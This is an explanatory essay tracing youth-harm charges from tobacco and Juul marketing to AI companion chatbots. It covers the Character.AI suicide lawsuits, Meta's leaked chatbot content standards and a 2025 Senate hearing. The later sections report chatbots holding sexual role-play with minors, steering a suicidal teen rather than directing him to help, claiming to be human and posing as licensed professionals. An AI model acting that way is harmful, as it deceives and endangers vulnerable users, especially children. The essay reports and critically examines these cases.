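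Massachusetts had meanwhile banned outdoor tobacco advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, among other advertising rules. In *Lorillard v. Reilly*, decided on June 28, 2001, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the restrictions on cigarette advertisements. California's highest court had earlier let Janet Mangini's suit over Joe Camel proceed despite the same law. The Supreme Court struck down the outdoor ban for cigars and smokeless tobacco under the First Amendment. The ban would have covered about 90% of the land in the state's three largest cities, so a measure meant to protect children would also have kept much lawful advertising from adults. Simon, who admired Kessler's speech, had urged the government in 1995 to move cautiously here.

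Local governments kept their power over tobacco sales. They could still license sellers, limit where new shops could open and ban self-service displays, according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*.

### The 1998 settlement and the 2006 ruling

The states settled their lawsuits and got much of what Congress had refused them. Under the Master Settlement Agreement of November 23, 1998, the four largest cigarette makers promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies agreed not to target people under 18, directly or indirectly, and gave up cartoons, most billboards, branded clothing and most event sponsorship. The cartoon ban exempted pictures already on packs, so the ordinary camel stayed on the Camel pack.

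The states had sued mainly to recover what they had spent on medical care for sick smokers, nearly all of them adults, while the agreement's restrictions on conduct were mostly about children. The agreement did not require the states to spend the settlement money on reducing smoking. It also tied the annual payments to the number of cigarettes sold. This gave the states a financial interest in continued sales, which was awkward for a campaign to delegitimize the industry.

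The companies soon found other ways to promote cigarettes. Their marketing budget rose from about $6.7 billion in 1998 to $9.6 billion in 2000, when more than 80% of it went on promotion in shops and retail offers, according to Rabin's *Controlling the Retail Sales Environment*. Nearly half the shops in one California survey had tobacco advertisements within three feet of the floor, at a small child's eye level, and 23% displayed cigarettes close to the sweets.

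The fullest judgment on youth marketing came in *United States v. Philip Morris*, which the Justice Department brought in 1999 under the federal racketeering law. On August 17, 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler (no relation to the FDA's commissioner) found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She found that they had deliberately marketed to people under 21 to replace smokers who quit or died, tracked young people's behaviour and tastes, and falsely denied doing so. The FTC had never obtained such a finding against Reynolds.

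The court's remedy was much narrower than its finding. The government had asked the companies to surrender $280 billion in profits, but an appeal court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Judge Kessler therefore did not order the companies to surrender profits. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects, which included addiction and second-hand smoke but not youth marketing. Appeals over the wording delayed the first newspaper statements until November 2017.

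### The Tobacco Control Act of 2009

Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Senate passed it by 79 votes to 17 and the House by 307 to 97, and President Obama signed it on June 22, 2009. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill. Its rivals suspected that limits on advertising would protect the leading brand.

The act banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour. It also told the FDA to bring back the 1996 rule, which the agency did on March 19, 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes* (2010). After *Lorillard*, the FDA left out the billboard ban and asked for comments on a new version. Federal courts then blocked the requirement that ads use only black-and-white text,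 again because it would have restricted too much advertising meant for adults. The age check, the limits on vending machines and the ban on branded merchandise survived.

Congress also protected the adult market. The FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, and the 2009 act stopped it from raising the minimum age above 18 on its own. But it can order changes that affect every smoker. In January 2025 it proposed capping nicotine at a level low enough to make cigarettes minimally addictive or non-addictive, close to what Kessler and his staff had discussed 30 years earlier. Much of the FDA's case again concerned the young. It estimated that the cap would keep 48 million people from starting to smoke by 2100. A charge about children can therefore support changing the product for adults too, if the regulator has the power to change it.

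### Why fewer teenagers smoke

Youth smoking was rising when the FDA wrote its rule and fell steeply soon after. The University of Michigan's long-running Monitoring the Future survey asks American students whether they have smoked in the past 30 days.

| Grade | 1991 | 1996 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th (about 13–14) | 14.3% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| 10th (about 15–16) | 20.8% | 30.4% | 16.7% |
| 12th (about 17–18) | 28.3% | 34.0% | 24.4% |

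The smoking rate among 12th graders peaked at 36.5% in 1997 and was below 3% by 2024. The FDA had wanted to halve teenage smoking in seven years. Smoking among the youngest students halved on that schedule, although the Supreme Court had struck down the FDA's rule and most of it had never taken effect.

Price is probably a large part of the explanation. The biggest companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack when they signed the 1998 settlement, many states raised their cigarette taxes, and in 2009 the federal tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01. Economists have generally found teenagers more sensitive to price than adults. Laws against smoking in workplaces and restaurants also spread, making smoking less convenient and less normal for everyone. Rabin (2015), in *Tobacco Control*, credits public information, smoke-free laws and taxes with most of the long decline in smoking, and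 considers litigation and advertising controls less successful.

This separates the causes too neatly, because the 1998 price rise was itself a result of litigation. The settlement also paid for the American Legacy Foundation, whose "truth" advertisements told teenagers that cigarette companies were manipulating them. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads*, compared places with more and less exposure to the campaign and attributed about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to it. By that estimate, other causes account for most of the fall, but the effect is large for a single campaign, and this one worked by delegitimizing the industry.

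Adult smoking also fell, from about 25% in 1997 to under 12% in 2022. Youth Today's *Tobacco Free Haze* (2000), an opinion article that accused the anti-smoking movement of being obsessed with youth, pointed out that teenage and adult smoking were both highest in Kentucky and both lowest in Utah. Teenagers may copy adults, or both may respond to local prices and customs. Either way, the correlation suggests that measures aimed at adults can do a good deal for children.

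### The youth access trap

Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the focus on sales to minors could help the industry. Glantz (1996), in *Preventing tobacco use*, called this "the youth access trap". If the wrong is selling cigarettes to children, selling them to adults looks acceptable, and a company that asks for identification looks responsible. The companies were already telling teenagers that smoking was for adults, which makes it attractive to a 15-year-old who wants to be an adult. Glantz feared that strict enforcement would make cigarettes more appealing by making them feel forbidden.

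Company papers support the political half of his argument. In 1995 Philip Morris prepared talking points on youth access for its main customers, predicting that if it could "seize the moral high ground", it would be "protecting our industry for decades to come". The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, had trained shopkeepers to refuse sales to minors, and used the same network of shops to get early warning of local smoking restrictions. In Ohio, Philip Morris worked to pass a 1995 bill that appeared to be mostly about youth access but would also have limited local health boards' power to regulate smoking. The bill failed. OpenAI faced similar suspicion when it sponsored a California ballot measure on children's safety.

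Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether age limits reduce smoking. Fichtenberg and Glantz reviewed eight studies in 2002 and found no link between shopkeepers' compliance and the number of teenagers who smoked. Teenagers can get cigarettes from friends and relatives, and 65% of young smokers in one national survey had done so in the previous month. Gilpin and colleagues, by contrast, followed two groups of California adolescents and found that those who thought cigarettes were easy to get were more likely to become smokers when enforcement was stricter, but not when it was lax. Rabin, who reviews all this work, considers the benefit unproven but would keep age limits as one part of a wider programme.

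The two sides were partly judging different things. When shopkeepers ignore an age limit, we can't learn from it what would happen if teenagers really found cigarettes hard to buy, and many of the early programmes barely reduced the supply. Defenders of age limits also reject the choice Glantz seems to pose between checking identification and raising taxes, since a state can do both at once.

The best case for age limits is the higher minimum of 21. Where the limit is 18, an 18-year-old student can buy cigarettes and pass them to younger friends, while a 21-year-old is much less likely to be at the same school. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its minimum age to 21 in 2005. Between 2006 and 2010, smoking among its high school students fell from 13% to 7%, while in 16 nearby communities it fell from 15% to 12%. A single town may differ from its neighbours in other ways, but in 2015 the Institute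 of Medicine reviewed the idea and also expected that it would benefit 15- to 17-year-olds most. Congress made 21 the national minimum on December 20, 2019.

That law only partly fits the trap. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, supported it, as Glantz might have predicted. But it took away the right of millions of adults aged 18 to 20 to buy cigarettes, so concern for children did change the rules for some adults, though the law didn't change the cigarettes themselves.

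### The companies' own prevention campaigns

Cigarette makers also paid for campaigns that told teenagers not to smoke. Philip Morris set up a Youth Smoking Prevention department in 1998 with a budget of $100 million a year and put a former senior vice-president of marketing and sales in charge, according to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. The department's best-known advertisements used the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke."

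Landman, Ling and Glantz used internal documents that litigation had made public to study the purpose of such programmes. According to UCSF (2002), they found that the programmes often stressed that smoking was an "adult" choice. In one key document, the Tobacco Institute hoped that this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". The researchers concluded that the programmes did more harm than good, and that the industry should not be allowed to run or directly fund them.

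The effect on teenagers needs its own evidence, because a bad motive does not prove that an advertisement fails. *Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) used telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds before the "truth" campaign and ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements held stronger views against tobacco, while those who had seen Philip Morris's generally did not and were more open to the idea of smoking. These results call for some caution, because the foundation that ran "truth" employed several of the researchers, and teenagers already curious about smoking may be more likely to remember a cigarette company's advertisement.

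*Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth Smoking-Related Beliefs* (Wakefield and colleagues, 2006), a later and much larger study, avoided the problem of memory by matching television ratings from 75 media markets with surveys of 103,172 students. Exposure to the companies' advertisements for teenagers had little relation to what students thought or did. But older students with more exposure to the advertisements for parents, which urged parents to talk to their children about smoking, were more likely to intend to smoke and slightly more likely to have smoked in the past month. In 2012 the Surgeon General concluded that the industry's programmes had not been shown to affect youth smoking, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes. There is therefore good evidence that the programmes did nothing useful, but weaker evidence that they increased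 smoking.

### Juul

The next major target of the child-harm charge was Juul, an e-cigarette that might help adults stop smoking. It went on sale in 2015 and was about the size of a USB memory stick. It delivered nicotine efficiently without burning tobacco, and came in flavours such as mango and mint. Its launch advertisements showed young models in bright colours. Massachusetts later alleged the company had bought advertising space on websites for children and teenagers, including those of Nickelodeon and Cartoon Network. Juul said it had never marketed to minors and that its customers were adult smokers.

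The FDA called youth vaping an epidemic in September 2018. The evidence came from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which *Tobacco Product Use and Associated Factors Among Middle and High School Students* describes as the only nationally representative survey of middle and high school students that covers only tobacco. The table shows the share of high school students who had used each product in the past 30 days.

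| Year | E-cigarettes | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 8.1% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 1.7% |

The rise in vaping from 2017 to 2019 was far larger and faster than any rise in smoking that surveys found in the Joe Camel years. Critics of Juul could therefore cite survey data instead of inferring an increase in use from one brand's market share. The harm was less certain than the increase in use. Nicotine is addictive at any age, but vaping is much less dangerous than smoking, and cigarette use kept falling while vaping rose. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but they may be the ones who would have smoked anyway.

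The states moved faster against Juul than they had against cigarettes. North Carolina settled for $40 million in June 2021. Juul agreed to pay $438.5 million to 33 states and Puerto Rico in September 2022, and $462 million to six more states and the District of Columbia in April 2023. With smaller settlements, the total passed $1 billion. Juul admitted no wrongdoing. The 2022 agreement barred it from funding education programmes in schools and from using cartoons or showing anyone under 35 in its marketing. These terms drew partly on experience with Joe Camel and "Think. Don't Smoke."

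Juul had stopped selling its fruit and mint flavours in 2019, before any of these settlements. Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the company in December 2018, and valued that stake at about $250 million when giving it up in March 2023.

On June 23, 2022, the FDA ordered Juul's remaining products off the market. It based the order on gaps and contradictions in the company's safety data, including data on chemicals that might leak from the pods, not on youth vaping. A court suspended the order the next day, and the FDA soon put it on hold and withdrew it in 2024. On July 17, 2025, the agency authorized the Juul device with tobacco and menthol pods. The 2009 act requires the FDA to weigh the chance that tobacco users will stop against the chance that nonusers will start. The FDA decided that the benefit to adults who switched completely from cigarettes outweighed the risk to young people.

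Weiss (2024), in *The Regulatory Capture of FDA Tobacco Policy*, argues that a coalition of anti-tobacco groups had captured the agency's policy, and contrasts it with Britain's approach to e-cigarettes. The complaint has some force for adult smokers, who lose a less harmful substitute if concern about teenagers takes it off the market while cigarettes stay on sale. But a quarter of high school students were vaping in 2019, and a regulator that ignored them would have failed the same legal test. By 2025 the FDA's decision was easier, because fewer teenagers vaped and most of those who did had moved to brands other than Juul. In the 2024 survey, about one in eight young vapers had used Juul, while more than a third had used Elf Bar, a Chinese disposable brand that the FDA had never authorized.

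## Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer

The case against Character.AI began with the death of one boy, Sewell Setzer, and a written record of many of the conversations that his mother blamed for it, whereas the cases against cigarettes and Juul relied mostly on surveys, market shares and company documents.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021 after leaving Google, where both had worked on chatbots. They opened the app to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

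### How the app works

A user chooses a character to talk to, such as a celebrity, a fictional figure or an interviewer for job practice, or creates a new one. According to the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), the form for creating a character asks for a name, a tagline, a short description, a greeting and a longer "definition", which often contains sample dialogue. Users can also write a persona for themselves. After the greeting, a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, writes everything the character says. The model draws on the conversation so far, so a love story tends to continue as one. The user can return to it every day.

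The description guides the model, but the model does not always follow it. In one test, the plaintiff's lawyers created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone. Within a few exchanges, she kissed the tester, whose account gave an age of 13. Creators cannot read other users' conversations with their characters, so only the company could have noticed such failures.

Many features made the characters seem human. Three dots appeared before a reply, as if someone were typing. Characters stuttered, said "um" and, in later versions, spoke aloud. Each chat carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up, but when a technology commentator's team asked one character whether it was human, it replied that it was a person behind a screen, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*.

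The plaintiff's lawyers argued that the company had a financial reason to encourage long conversations. They estimated that the app cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99, which would bring in only about $1.4 million. In their view, the conversations were worth more to the company than the subscriptions because it used them to train its models. In a later filing, they said that nearly two million people a day used the app in 2023, for an average of two hours each. These figures make the motive plausible but do not prove that the company set out to make the app addictive, since people also spend hours on entertainment they enjoy.

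### Sewell Setzer and the chat logs

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, started using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. By early summer, according to the complaint, he was spending much more time alone in his room and had left the school basketball team. He later paid for a subscription with his snack money. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI saw him five times that autumn, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media.

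On February 23, 2024, Setzer's parents took away his phone after he got into trouble at school. He found it five days later, exchanged a few messages with the Dany character and died that evening.

The logs show that characters engaged in sexual role-play with a boy who had mentioned his age in his chats. He also talked about suicide, and the Dany character kept returning to the subject. When he expressed doubt about going through with it, the character replied that this was no reason not to. But in another exchange he promised to "keep living" for her sake, and she promised not to hurt herself either. In the last exchange, he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and she replied, "please do my sweet king".

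Those last words do not mention death, and within the story "home" could have meant a reunion. A person who remembered the earlier conversations might have understood the danger. His mother, Megan Garcia, told the Senate that the app had no mechanism to protect him or alert an adult (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

The public has seen only part of the record. Users could rewrite a character's replies, and Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that Sewell had written the most sexually graphic replies. Garcia's lawyers acknowledge in the complaint that some replies carry an "edited" label and that they could not see the originals, though the company presumably could. Her lawyers saw further messages from Sewell's last minutes, but Garcia said she had not been allowed to read them because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

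Even a complete log could not show what would have happened without the app. Sewell's decline began within weeks of his first using it. That timing fits Garcia's account, but it also fits the possibility that he was already becoming depressed and went to the app for comfort, and that his depression and his use of the app then made each other worse. His journal is better evidence of how much the character mattered to him. He wrote that he could not go a day without her and, after losing his phone, that he would do anything to be with her again. Whatever started his distress, his attachment to her was clearly part of it by the end.

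### Design, warnings and deception

Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in federal court on October 22, 2024. The table lists her main claims and how Judge Anne Conway ruled on them in May 2025.

| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The app lacked age checks, imitated people and gave users no way to exclude indecent content | Could proceed, as far as it concerned design |
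| Failure to warn | The company did not warn parents or children of the danger | Could proceed |
| Deceptive practice | Characters claimed to be real people or licensed therapists | Could proceed |
| Negligence | The company released an app that it knew carried risks | Could proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | The company profited from Sewell's fees and personal data | Could proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

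To support the design claim, her lawyers listed changes that they said would have made the app safer. Some, such as keeping explicit material from minors, would have left the adult product largely unchanged. Others, such as stopping characters from saying "I", speaking in realistic voices or expressing personal opinions, would have changed it for everyone, and an app with all these changes would hardly be a companion chatbot.

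The app was rated for ages 12 and up until the summer of 2024. In her claim about warnings, Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off it had she known the danger. The defence objected that she had not shown that she monitored his technology or normally read warnings. Conway did not require her to show this at such an early stage. On deception, the judge accepted the allegation that Sewell believed the characters were real, but noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that he believed his chatbot therapist had a licence.

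Garcia's lawyers used a research paper as evidence of what the company knew. Shazeer and De Freitas had co-written it at Google, and it warned that people extend social expectations to humanlike chatbots even when they know they are not talking to a person. The founders therefore understood, before most people did, that users might become attached. The paper does not show that they knew the app was injuring children, and it is weaker evidence than the Reynolds papers, which included counts of 14-year-old smokers.

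The parties also disputed Google's connection with the app. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had supplied technology and essential computing power, and that the founders had left Google to release a product it considered too risky. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehired both men. Google told CBS News that it had no part in developing Character.AI, and Shazeer said in a court filing that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure. Conway dismissed Alphabet but kept Google in the case as an alleged component supplier and accomplice.

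### What the judge decided about speech

At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

The company's main defence was the First Amendment. According to Courthouse News, the company cited earlier suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she thought it had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. At this stage, she wrote, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech.

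Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and the company could have tried again with better arguments. She also did not decide whether the First Amendment would defeat Garcia's claims if the output did count as speech. Her order does not bind other courts.

Free-speech advocates still objected. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong to doubt that chatbots' words are speech. They have a point, because a reader can take an idea from a text no matter who or what wrote it. The lack of a human speaker was a less obvious reason for doubt once Conway had accepted that the users' rights mattered.

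The company might have won that argument and still lost the case. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction is easy to apply to the missing age check, since the complaint would be the same whatever the characters said. It is harder to apply to the claim about human mannerisms, because a character's "um" is both a design choice and part of what it says.

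Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Garcia's lawyers also argued that it did not apply because the company's own model had generated the replies.

### Juliana Peralta and the later suits

Two Texas families sued in December 2024. One of them alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself, Michigan Public (2024) reported. In September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which also represented Garcia, announced three more suits.

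One lawsuit came from the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, who died in November 2023, more than three months before Sewell. Her parents told CBS News that she had mild anxiety but had been doing well until she became distant in her last few months. She had been confiding in a Character.AI chatbot, which answered with sympathy. When she mentioned suicide, it told her not to think that way, according to Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide*. Her family complained that the app never directed her to help, told her parents or stopped the conversation.

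Juliana's case therefore depended much less on the chatbot saying something cruel. It raised the question of what a company owes a child who reveals such thoughts to its product. Providing a link to a crisis line takes little effort and is hard to object to. Ending the conversation is riskier, because it could leave a distressed child with nobody to talk to.

The other two girls survived. "Nina", a 15-year-old in New York, attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app, and wrote that the bots "made me feel loved". Sewell had also recently lost access. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are a reason for parents and companies to be careful when ending a child's access. The third girl's parents had blocked the internet and any app they had not approved, but she still reached Character.AI, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025).

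### How many teenagers use companion chatbots

A handful of lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. The most widely quoted survey figure, which CBS News used in its report on the Colorado suits, is that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions at least once. It comes from a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. About half of the teenagers used them at least a few times a month.

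In the same survey, about a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done, while 39% said they had applied social skills practised with a companion to real life. Both results are hard to interpret, since "uncomfortable" could describe anything from a silly answer to a sexual advance, and teenagers may be poor judges of their own social skills. Common Sense Media also campaigns to keep these products away from minors.

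The Pew Research Center asked American teenagers about particular products that autumn, shortly before Character.AI restricted its service, and found that 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. The 72% therefore probably includes many teenagers who used a general assistant for company, or who tried a companion once out of curiosity. Pew's figures don't measure how many teenagers used chatbots for company either, because they include those who used ChatGPT only for homework.

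Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, another companion app, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These were adults who had chosen to use the app, and the study had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about 13-year-olds. But it is a reason to count possible benefits as well as deaths. A survey of this size is also too small to detect rare harms, since it would almost certainly include no one affected by a serious harm that occurs in one user in 100,000.

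### The under-18 restriction and the settlements

When Garcia sued, Ruoti told CBS News that the experience was "the same for any age". The company had added a self-harm resource. It promised stricter protections for minors, a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the characters were not real people.

A year later, on October 29, 2025, Character.AI went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The change took effect by November 25. Until then, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day at first, then reduced the limit as the deadline approached, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters.

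Character.AI withdrew its central feature from minors but not adults, whereas Reynolds had given up a cartoon and gone on selling the same cigarettes. The restriction depended heavily on age assurance, for which the company planned to combine its own age-estimating model with outside tools. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes child safety advocates' praise for the decision and questions about the age checks. A system that looked for clues in conversations might well have identified Sewell as a minor, because he had mentioned his age, but a teenager who knew about the limit would have reason to hide theirs.

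Garcia reached a settlement in principle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, according to a January 7, 2026, court filing. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the agreements still needed final approval, according to Dawn.

Because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court would review Conway's ruling on speech. Much of the plaintiffs' evidence about what the founders knew also remained secret. The plaintiffs had obtained about 430 documents from Shazeer and questioned both founders under oath, but many of the important passages in the public version of their filing are redacted. Janet Mangini's settlement with Reynolds, by contrast, had required the release of the company's papers on youth marketing.

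A private settlement does not stop a state from suing, and Kentucky sued Character.AI the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot-harm suit by any state. Kentucky sought at least $2,000 per violation of its consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to Legal Reader. The company replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor, a complaint that applied to adults as much as to children.

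Character.AI's bankruptcy makes large penalties harder to collect, and a buyer of the business might not want to keep the restriction on minors.

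## Meta's leaked chatbot rules and the Senate hearing of September 2025

Megan Garcia had to sue to find out what Character.AI's founders knew, and much of what her lawyers obtained stayed secret. The most damaging document about chatbots and children came from another company, Meta, and became public through Reuters, which published *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* on August 14, 2025.

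### What the rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It defined which replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the document stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

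Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and describe a child as attractive. One reply that the standards allowed praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that the standards banned describing sexual actions to a child in role-play. They also banned describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other sections let chatbots argue that one race was less intelligent than another, or write false stories if the stories carried a disclaimer.

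Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but conceded that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new version.

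Several passages in the 200-page document dealt with the same subject, which makes an error harder to believe than if there had been only one bad example. The cut-off at 13 also suggests that somebody had thought about how far a chatbot could go with children of different ages. Meta has a better defence in the document's warning that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The standards set the limit of what the company would tolerate, and the published passages contain no instruction to make a chatbot flirt with a child.

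### Five weeks of official responses

| Date in 2025 | Days after the Reuters report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | 1 | Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Meta |
| August 19 | 5 | A bipartisan group of senators wrote to Meta |
| August 25 | 11 | Attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions wrote to AI companies |
| September 11 | 28 | The FTC ordered seven companies to supply information |
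| September 16 | 33 | Hawley's subcommittee heard from parents |
| September 18 | 35 | Hawley extended his investigation to four more companies |

Hawley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to demand every draft of the standards and enough documents to establish who had decided to change them, when and why. He also asked how long the rules had been in force and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators. Hawley is a Republican from Missouri, but Democrats also signed the letter sent four days later, Chalfant (2025) reported in *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*.

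The Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025), representing 42 states and two territories, wrote to 13 recipients, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Apple. They accused Meta at length and cited lawsuits involving Google and Character.AI, but alleged nothing specific against Anthropic or OpenAI, so the letter was partly a warning to companies that had not yet been accused. The Raine family sued OpenAI the next day. The attorneys general wrote, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." But they also wrote "We need you to succeed" and wished the companies well in the race for AI dominance, which suggests they were not trying to delegitimize the industry.

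The attorneys general were less careful with the evidence. They quoted Reuters' summary, a phrase about flirting and romantic role-play, as if it were the wording of Meta's rules. They also applied it to children "as young as eight", although the eight-year-old came from the separate example about describing a child's body.

The FTC voted 3–0 to send its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies made money from users' attention, how they approved characters, and how they tested for harm to children before and after release. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, because the FTC issued them under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

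Reuters had published a second story on the same day, about a man with a cognitive impairment who died while travelling to meet a chatbot character he believed was real (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). Neither Hawley's letter nor the one from the attorneys general mentions him. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford pointed out that anyone lonely may be vulnerable, and worried that policymakers would rely too much on age limits. The attorneys general had set aside the passages on race and false information as outside the scope of their letter, though many intended to return to the subject.

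### The hearing

Three parents testified before Hawley's subcommittee on September 16. Garcia and Matthew Raine had each lost a son. Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had confided in ChatGPT. The third parent, a Texas mother who had sued Character.AI as Jane Doe, had a son living in a residential treatment centre. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), also records testimony from Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

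No company sent a witness, so nobody contested the parents' allegations under oath. Hawley said he had invited several companies and had asked Zuckerberg directly to come or send someone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an article on teenagers' safety on the morning of the hearing. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all told NPR that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer (*Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now they are sounding an alarm*).

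The parents asked for different things. Garcia asked for proper age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, and for companies to release their research. Doe wanted safety testing and outside certification before an AI product reaches children. She also wanted families to be able to sue in open court. She said Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration under a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He considered parental controls the bare minimum, because he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam either.

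Garcia's age limit would leave the adult product unchanged, while Raine's demand would change it for everyone. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) objects to age verification and blanket bans as failed ideas from social media policy, and argues that they would cut children off from useful tools. That criticism applies much more to Garcia's proposal than to Raine's. Doe's request for testing before release comes closest to what people worried about frontier AI want, and IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* describes growing common ground between the two groups of advocates.

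Seven senators took part.

| Senator | Party | What they offered |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Republican | His bill to let victims and their parents sue the companies |
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican | The Kids Online Safety Act, and a possible subpoena for Meta |
| Katie Britt | Republican | Support for safeguards, but no particular bill |
| Richard Durbin | Democrat | The AI LEAD Act, a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems |
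| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | Chatbot rules, either in the Kids Online Safety Act or in a separate bill |
| Amy Klobuchar | Democrat | Federal rules, and opposition to blocking state AI laws |
| Peter Welch | Democrat | Support, with no promise of when or whether relief would come |

Hawley and Durbin agreed that the main remedy was to let families sue the companies. Hawley focused on a chatbot that had mocked a family's Christian faith and turned a son against his parents, while Blumenthal compared chatbots to cars with defective brakes, but both supported this remedy. When Klobuchar asked whether anyone thought Congress should stop states from regulating AI, no witness did.

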